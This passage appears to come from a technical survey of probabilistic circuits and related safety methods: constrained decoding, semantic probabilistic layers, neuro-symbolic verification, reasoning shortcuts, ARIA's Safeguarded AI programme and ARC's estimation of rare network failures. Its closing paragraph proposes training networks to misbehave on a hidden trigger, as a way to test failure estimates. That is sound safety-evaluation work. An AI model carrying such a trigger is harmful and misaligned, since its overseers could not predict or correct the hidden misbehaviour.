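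*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) combines a diffusion language model's predictions directly with an automaton, without using an HMM to approximate the language model. The combination can be computed exactly because, at each step, the model predicts many positions independently of one another. The samples follow the combined distribution exactly, but the model's independence assumption is still an approximation.

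Other researchers have applied Ctrl-G to new tasks. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses it to write robot plans in a valid format. On one benchmark of household tasks, Llama 3 8B with this system beat every model on the leaderboard, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, though these models are now old. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G during training to make a model try particular patterns of reasoning, so the circuit influences what the network learns as well as what it writes.

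### Semantic probabilistic layers

A circuit can also replace the last layer of a neural network. Many networks predict several yes-or-no labels at once and treat them as independent, so they can contradict themselves. The semantic probabilistic layer, which Ahmed and colleagues designed, rules this out. For an input x and a set of labels y, it computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Σ_y q(y | x) × c(x, y).

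This is the same calculation as conditioning the plant circuit on the shutdown rule. The circuit c again encodes the rules and is compatible with q, whose weights now come from the neural network.

Suppose a network looks at a picture and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "animal" a probability of 0.45. If we accept every label above 0.5, the picture shows a cat that is not an animal. The layer removes that combination and rescales the others:

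| Labels | Independent probabilities | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat, animal | 0.27 | 0.403 |
| cat, not animal | 0.33 | 0 |
| not cat, animal | 0.18 | 0.269 |
| neither | 0.22 | 0.328 |

The most likely answer is now a cat that is an animal. The network also trains with this layer in place, so it can learn to assign probability to answers the rules allow. An older method, the semantic loss, penalises rule-breaking only during training, so the network may still break the rules afterwards.

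In the main experiment, a network received a map from the computer game Warcraft II, divided into a 12 × 12 grid, and predicted the minimum-weight route from one corner to the opposite corner.

| Output layer | Valid paths | Exactly the cheapest path |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Independent labels, trained with semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% |

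The new layer produced only valid paths, and many more of them were correct. But a valid path can still be wrong. In a second experiment, on small grids with missing edges, all the layer's paths were valid but only 37.6% matched the correct path.

The layer's circuit defines the network's output distribution, so its probabilities are exact for the whole system, whereas Ctrl-G's circuit only approximates another model. Finding the most likely answer requires a deterministic circuit, and Ahmed and colleagues often used an approximate max-product pass instead. That pass always gives an answer that satisfies the rules, but it may not be the most likely one.

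### Predicting several tokens at once

Circuits can also make language models faster. Some models predict a window of future tokens at once, but usually treat them as independent. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for a capital of South Africa. If the model assigns equal probability to "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" and samples each letter independently, half of its answers will start with "Cr" or "Pa". A mixture with one component for each city avoids this problem.

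One method uses a circuit to represent the joint distribution of the next 8 or 16 bytes (roughly, characters). The language model computes the circuit's weights from the text so far, and the circuit drafts all of those bytes. The original language model then checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the bytes before the first one it rejects. Other researchers had already developed this draft-and-check procedure, called speculative decoding.

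Grivas and colleagues adapted two models that read and write bytes:

| Model | Speed compared with one byte at a time | Speed compared with independent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| EvaByte, 6.5 billion parameters | 5.15 times | 1.17 times |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, byte version | 2.24 times | 1.17 times |

Most of the speed-up therefore comes from predicting several bytes at once, and the circuit adds 17%. A more accurate circuit doesn't always help, because it takes longer to run. A hidden Markov model produced the drafts that the language model accepted most often, but a tree-shaped circuit was faster overall because it can generate many bytes in parallel. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary language models. Their vocabularies are hundreds of times larger, so storing the predictions during training would take too much memory with more than about four mixture components.

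Although the circuit is only an approximation, the checking step guarantees that the output matches the language model's own. If the model always picks its most likely next byte, the text is identical to what the model would produce without the circuit, and if it samples at random, the text has the same probability distribution. A bad circuit only makes the system slower. The checking step does not correct the language model's own mistakes.

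### Checking a network and a circuit together

In other systems, a neural network interprets an image and a circuit reasons about what the network found. To verify such a system, we have to ask how a change in the image could affect the circuit's answer. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, consider a self-driving car with two networks. One estimates the probability r of a red light and the probability c of a car in front. The other chooses to brake with probability b and to accelerate otherwise. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. A circuit computes the probability that the networks' outputs obey it:

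P(rule) = b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c).

Suppose that small changes to the image can move b between 0.6 and 0.8, r between 0.5 and 0.7, and c between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest possible value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. As with uncertain weights, finding the exact limit can require trying 2ⁿ combinations for n network outputs. It is harder still if nobody has compiled the rule into a circuit.

Manginas and colleagues instead calculate with ranges through both the networks and the circuit, as one computation. This method doesn't use the fact that the probabilities of braking and accelerating add up to 1, so in the example it gives a lower limit of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. That is still above 0.5, which proves that the system is more likely than not to obey the rule for every allowed change to the image.

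They tested the method on dashcam images, with two small networks that were right about 97% and 96% of the time:

| Largest change to any pixel | Images proved safe from a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each proof took less than a tenth of a second, but the changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change an ordinary digital image can record is about 0.004, so all these proofs would cover changes too small to store in the image file. A failed proof doesn't show that a violation is possible, since the ranges may be too wide.

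Most of the imprecision came from the neural networks. In another test, a network classified up to five handwritten digits and a circuit added them. With five digits, using exact bounds for the circuit increased the share of proved cases only from 76.67% to 78.31%, so better methods for circuits would prove few additional cases. The proofs also cover only the networks' outputs, not whether those outputs are correct. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.01 to a red light that is really there, accelerating through it still satisfies the rule.

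### Is a guarantee about the output enough?

Advocates reply that users often need the output only to meet a specific requirement. A program that reads a language model's answer needs it in the correct format, and a delivery robot needs a connected route. Nobody has to understand the network's neurons to meet either requirement. Ahmed and colleagues note that invalid predictions can be harmful and expensive in areas such as drug discovery, and their layer prevents them in any network it is attached to. The guarantee also still holds after the network is retrained, while an explanation of its neurons might have to be redone.

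*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for a fixed chain of reasoning, constraining the final answer generally makes it more accurate. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by a number no greater than 1, so no valid answer becomes less likely. However, a wrong answer in the right format can gain more probability than the correct one, as 00000 did among the binary strings. Constraining the reasoning itself helps only under further conditions.

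Constraining a neural network with a circuit works best when the rule captures everything the user needs, which is uncommon. Zhang and colleagues found 293 school mathematics problems in which TULU2-7B had left out some of the given numbers. They used Ctrl-G to encourage the model to use those numbers and took a majority vote over sixteen attempts. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%. Using the given numbers is easy to specify as a rule, but most of the answers were still wrong.

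A simpler option for a user who needs only a valid output is to let the language model write freely and discard any text that breaks the rule. As with sampling from a circuit, this is exact but slow when success is rare. TULU2-7B alone met both a phrase and a length constraint in only 1% of continuations, so retrying could easily take a hundred attempts. As language models get better at following instructions, fewer tasks will need a circuit to enforce a rule.

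*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes another alternative, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then generates the constrained version with the draft in its context. The draft makes valid tokens more likely, so masking changes the model's distribution less. At a single step, masking changes the distribution by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ln(1/m), where m is the probability the model gave to valid tokens. The divergence is 4.6 if m is 0.01 and 0.1 if m is 0.9.

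An output guarantee is least useful when a valid answer can still do harm. A language model can write a dangerous instruction in the required format, and a planner can produce a valid plan that damages something the rules don't cover. To predict such cases, a user would need to know how the network chooses among valid outputs. In Ctrl-G, that choice still depends mostly on the language model. The HMM was trained only on text the language model generated, so it contains no information about the computation that produced the text.

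## From a guarantee about the model to a claim about the world

Exact inference computes exactly what a model implies, including the consequences of its mistakes. Before an engineer can use a circuit's answer to make a claim about a real plant, they need some idea of how far the circuit's distribution could be from the plant's.

### How much a small error matters

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a circuit is within total variation distance d of the true distribution, the probability it gives to any event is within d of the true probability.

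The two plant models with false-alarm rates of 0.02 and 0.05 are 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 apart. This distance is small for many purposes, but it is more than five times the engineer's limit of 0.005 on the probability of a fault without a shutdown. If we knew only that the plant circuit was within 0.027 of the real plant, we could conclude from its answer of 0.00495 that the true probability was below about 0.032, but not that it was within the limit.

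We usually don't know the distance, because we can't observe the true distribution. Developers judge learned circuits by their average log-likelihood on new data, which rare events hardly affect. For example, suppose the original plant circuit is correct, and a second circuit lowers the probability of a fault with an alarm but no shutdown from 0.00095 to 0.0001, adding the difference to the case where the shutdown works. The second circuit's average log-likelihood is only 0.0013 lower per record, but it underestimates the probability of this failure by a factor of almost ten.

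Replacing exact weights with ranges, as a credal circuit does, doesn't protect against a variable missing from the model, such as a power cut that silences the alarm and disables the shutdown valve at the same time.

### Unfamiliar data

Models often make their largest errors on data unlike their training data, so it helps if a system can recognise such data. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary circuits are not good at this, although researchers had often assumed they would be because their inference is exact.

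A circuit trained to classify photographs of house numbers was then run on other kinds of images. If an image doesn't show a digit, the circuit should spread its probability over many classes, which gives the prediction a high entropy. The test flagged an image as unfamiliar when the entropy was above a threshold. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, it flagged only 24% of the images in LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects.

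Bayes' rule helps explain how a circuit can be confident about an image it has no basis for classifying. Suppose a picture of a sofa has a density of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ under the class "3", 10⁻⁴⁰³ under the class "8", and far less under the others. If the classes are equally common, the circuit reports a "3" with probability 0.999. The calculation is correct under the assumption that every image shows a digit, which is false here.

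The density of the image itself, which Ventola and colleagues did not measure, is not a reliable test, because an image can have a high density without resembling the training data. For example, the product of 3,072 independent standard Gaussians is a very simple circuit. Nearly all its samples lie about 55 units from the centre, because each variable adds 1 on average to the squared distance. Almost none fall near the centre, even though the density there is about e¹⁵³⁶ times as high as at a typical sample. If the variables were the colour values of a small image, the centre might be a plain grey square.

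To improve detection, Ventola and colleagues imagine deleting edges below the sum nodes at random and measure how much the output varies. With neural networks, this technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, requires many passes. In a circuit, a program can propagate the mean and variance upwards in a single pass. If the inputs of a sum node have fixed values Nᵢ and each edge survives with probability q, then

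mean = q Σᵢ wᵢNᵢ  and  variance = q(1 − q) Σᵢ wᵢ²Nᵢ².

The scores below summarise how well each model flagged unfamiliar images over all thresholds. Higher is better.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with one-pass dropout | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron with 100 dropout passes | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
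| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet with 100 dropout passes | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

Without dropout, the circuit did worse than one neural network and better than the other, so exact inference gave it no consistent advantage. Dropout helped every model. At one reasonable threshold, the circuit with dropout wrongly rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and wrongly accepted 10.2% of the LSUN images.

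However, dropout doesn't directly measure how much evidence supports the weights. The variance formula includes the weights but not the number of records used to learn them, so the plant circuit would get the same variance whether its weights came from ten days of data or ten years. The circuits in these tests were also much smaller than the largest ones trained since.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

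A model can also fail because its variables don't mean what their names suggest. This is a particular risk when a logical layer applies rules to concepts that a neural network detects in an image, because the layer doesn't check whether the network has identified them correctly.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a system predicts well and reasons correctly, but from the wrong concepts. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data show the correct action for each image but don't label the lights or pedestrians. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light will still choose the right action every time. But if a developer reuses it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency,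 the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues show how to count such shortcuts. The network must classify "no red light and no pedestrian" correctly, because only this combination allows the car to drive on. It can classify each of the other three combinations as any of those three without changing the action. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to classify the combinations, only one of which is correct. More images of the same kind wouldn't rule out the other 26, because all 27 fit such images perfectly.

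They also tested on real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset. The system had to detect 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and predict which of four actions were possible. They used DeepProbLog, which compiles the rules to make inference practical and guarantees that predictions follow them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

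| What the training used | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, plus a penalty that encourages varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All of these | 68.3 | 61.7 |

All four versions followed the rules, but those with the best scores for actions had the worst scores for concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the score by about 21 points, so much of the problem came from the training, though some concepts may also be hard to see.

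Making each reported concept depend only on its true counterpart can sometimes prevent shortcuts. In the car example, only the correct way of reporting the concepts would remain. When DeepProbLog models learned to add two handwritten digits from training data that included every pair of digits, this restriction reduced the share of models with shortcuts from 96.7% to zero. It was not enough when the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the system scored 85.1 for the sums but 0.1 for the digits. In another test, training on sums and products together raised the score for digits to 99.8. Marconato and colleagues conclude that there is no general recipe for avoiding shortcuts.

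Later work still treats this as a problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that developers give symbols names like "pedestrian" and expect the model to learn matching concepts, but training may not ensure this. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy their constraints trivially without learning the intended concepts, especially when the constraints provide most of the training signal.

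### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make the link between a model and the world an explicit part of a safety argument. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
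- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. When neither is possible, it can be an estimate that approaches a correct bound as the verifier uses more computation.

They argue that testing alone is not enough for highly capable or safety-critical systems. Testers may miss a failure, and conditions may change after the tests. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, but other drivers might get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

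A world model can also miss a change of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible. This requirement is very demanding, but it at least puts the assumptions in a form that people can examine and dispute.

A probabilistic circuit could be used as a world model for a small, well-understood system. Fault trees, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention as an existing engineering method, are a natural candidate. They describe how combinations of component failures cause a system to fail, so they can be written as logical formulas and compiled into circuits. The specification would be a limit on the probability of failure. One pass through the circuit would compute that probability, and a certificate could show that the compilation was correct.

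The result would still depend on the assumptions in the tree. If two sensors each fail on a given journey with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability one in a million. If instead a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a power failure that disables both, which happens on one in 10,000 journeys, the probability that both fail is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A circuit can represent this dependence, but only if someone includes it or it can be learned from the data.

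Circuits are less suitable for more general world models. A finite circuit can't represent an unlimited future, and many physical systems have continuous dynamics that are hard to express with tractable sums and products. An AI system also changes its surroundings, so a verifier has to predict what would happen if the system acted differently. A joint distribution of past observations isn't enough for that without causal assumptions, and even with them the calculation can be intractable.

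### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, then search for proofs that the system is safe according to that model.

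Because the guarantee depends on the model, teams of people would have to audit it. They would need to understand the modelling language, which would also have to be suitable for formal proof. A typical specification would limit the probability that a system injures someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing.

These aims have much in common with the case for circuits, but the thesis does not require exact inference. It says that "exact reasoning may be intractable" and suggests using neural networks to approximate it or to guide a search. A simple program could then check certificates for the resulting bounds. The programme would also cover estimates that are only guaranteed to become correct with enough computation.

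The thesis gives an initial list of modelling languages that the programme hoped to unify, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, Bayesian networks and ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic programs. Probabilistic circuits aren't on the list, but they could still be useful as an internal representation, because software can compile many Bayesian networks and ProbLog programs into circuits. People would then audit the original model instead of the circuit. But the thesis also aims to cover infinite and continuous state spaces, and uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, so circuits could handle only part of the task.

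ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed this to general AI models improving faster than expected. Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team.

Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she says that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also considers a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The new thesis again mentions probabilistic graphical models but not probabilistic circuits.

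According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is spending £22 million of its £59 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are correct. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its main demonstrations will now provide less evidence about whether people can build reliable probabilistic models of the physical world.

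### Estimating a neural network's rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to keep the neural network and estimate how often it would fail. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagine a detector that labels each network output as catastrophic or not. Developers would estimate the probability of a catastrophe over some distribution of inputs, then train the network to reduce that probability. Random sampling is of little use for this if catastrophes are very rare.

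The group therefore looks for structure inside the network. In one of its examples, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, but observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

Like the sensor calculation, this estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If the same rare input triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. The method therefore has to find such dependencies. The resulting description of the network might be as large as the network itself. Neyman and colleagues do not expect people to understand it, so an algorithm would read it instead.

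*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. MLPs are simple neural networks in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before.

The algorithm calculates an approximate distribution for the neurons in each layer instead of running the network on examples. Suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs zero if the input is negative and the input itself otherwise. Its output has a mean of about 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341. A neuron in the next layer adds up many outputs like this with different weights, so its input is again roughly Gaussian, and the algorithm can repeat the calculation. It also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that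 describe the mean, the covariances and, at higher orders, how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

A probabilistic circuit's structure rules out the interactions that make such a calculation difficult, whereas ARC's algorithm approximates them.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, sampling needs more operations than their best method by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small target errors, with the error averaged over random weights. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

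The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. If an event has probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their method had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities around two in a million, about a hundredth of 1/N.

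These savings are in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its programs often take longer to run than sampling because they are not optimised for the hardware.

The larger limitation is that the networks were untrained. Training can create connections between neurons that the approximation ignores, and these may be what causes a dangerous output. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about such connections, updated at every training step, but has not yet shown how to do this for a realistic trained network.

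*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also from ARC, describes methods that are competitive with sampling for other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. Unlike knowledge compilation, which gives exact counts, these methods aim for good estimates on typical formulas. But ARC's methods for random neural networks "break down as the depth grows", according to the page for a 2026 contest that AIcrowd runs with ARC.

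The estimates are also not proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that they usually rest on a chain of heuristic assumptions, such as independence, and can be very inaccurate if these are wrong. ARC expects every such failure to have a structural explanation that could improve the estimate. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

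### What each approach has to assume

Exact inference in a world model is useful for safety only if the model includes the important causes of failure and gives them roughly the right probabilities. The specification must also describe the harm that people want to prevent, and the model must remain tractable at the necessary level of detail. If the model describes an AI system as well as its surroundings, it must also represent the system's behaviour accurately.

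ARC's approach avoids this last problem because it analyses the actual weights of the network. But it still needs a good detector of catastrophes and a realistic distribution of inputs. If an attacker looks for inputs that cause a failure, the failure may be far more common in use than under the assumed distribution. The method also has to find any structure that makes its heuristic assumptions wrong, even if training has made that structure hard to detect.

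The two approaches could be combined, with a circuit learned from real data describing the inputs and ARC's method analysing the network. ARC's current algorithm begins with the mean and covariances of the inputs, which the circuit can compute exactly. Errors in either the circuit or ARC's method could still make the final estimate wrong.

Researchers could test the case for world models by building a circuit from several years of a real industrial system's records and publishing its predicted failure rates before collecting new data. They would then compare the predictions with what happened, including after changes in equipment or operating conditions. Accurate predictions for rare combinations of failures would be especially good evidence, because a model can fit ordinary operation well and still get these wrong. The test should include conventional simulators and graphical models for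 comparison, to show whether the circuit's exact inference led to better decisions.

ARC's approach needs a similar test on trained networks. Researchers could choose an output that occurs about once in a million inputs, estimate its probability from the weights, and check it against billions of samples. They could also train some networks to misbehave on a trigger and ask a separate team, which doesn't know the trigger, to estimate how often the misbehaviour occurs. If the estimates stayed accurate as the networks became larger and deeper, developers would have less reason to replace a capable neural network with a more restricted model. If the estimates kept missing the triggered misbehaviour, a low estimate would be weak evidence that a network was safe.
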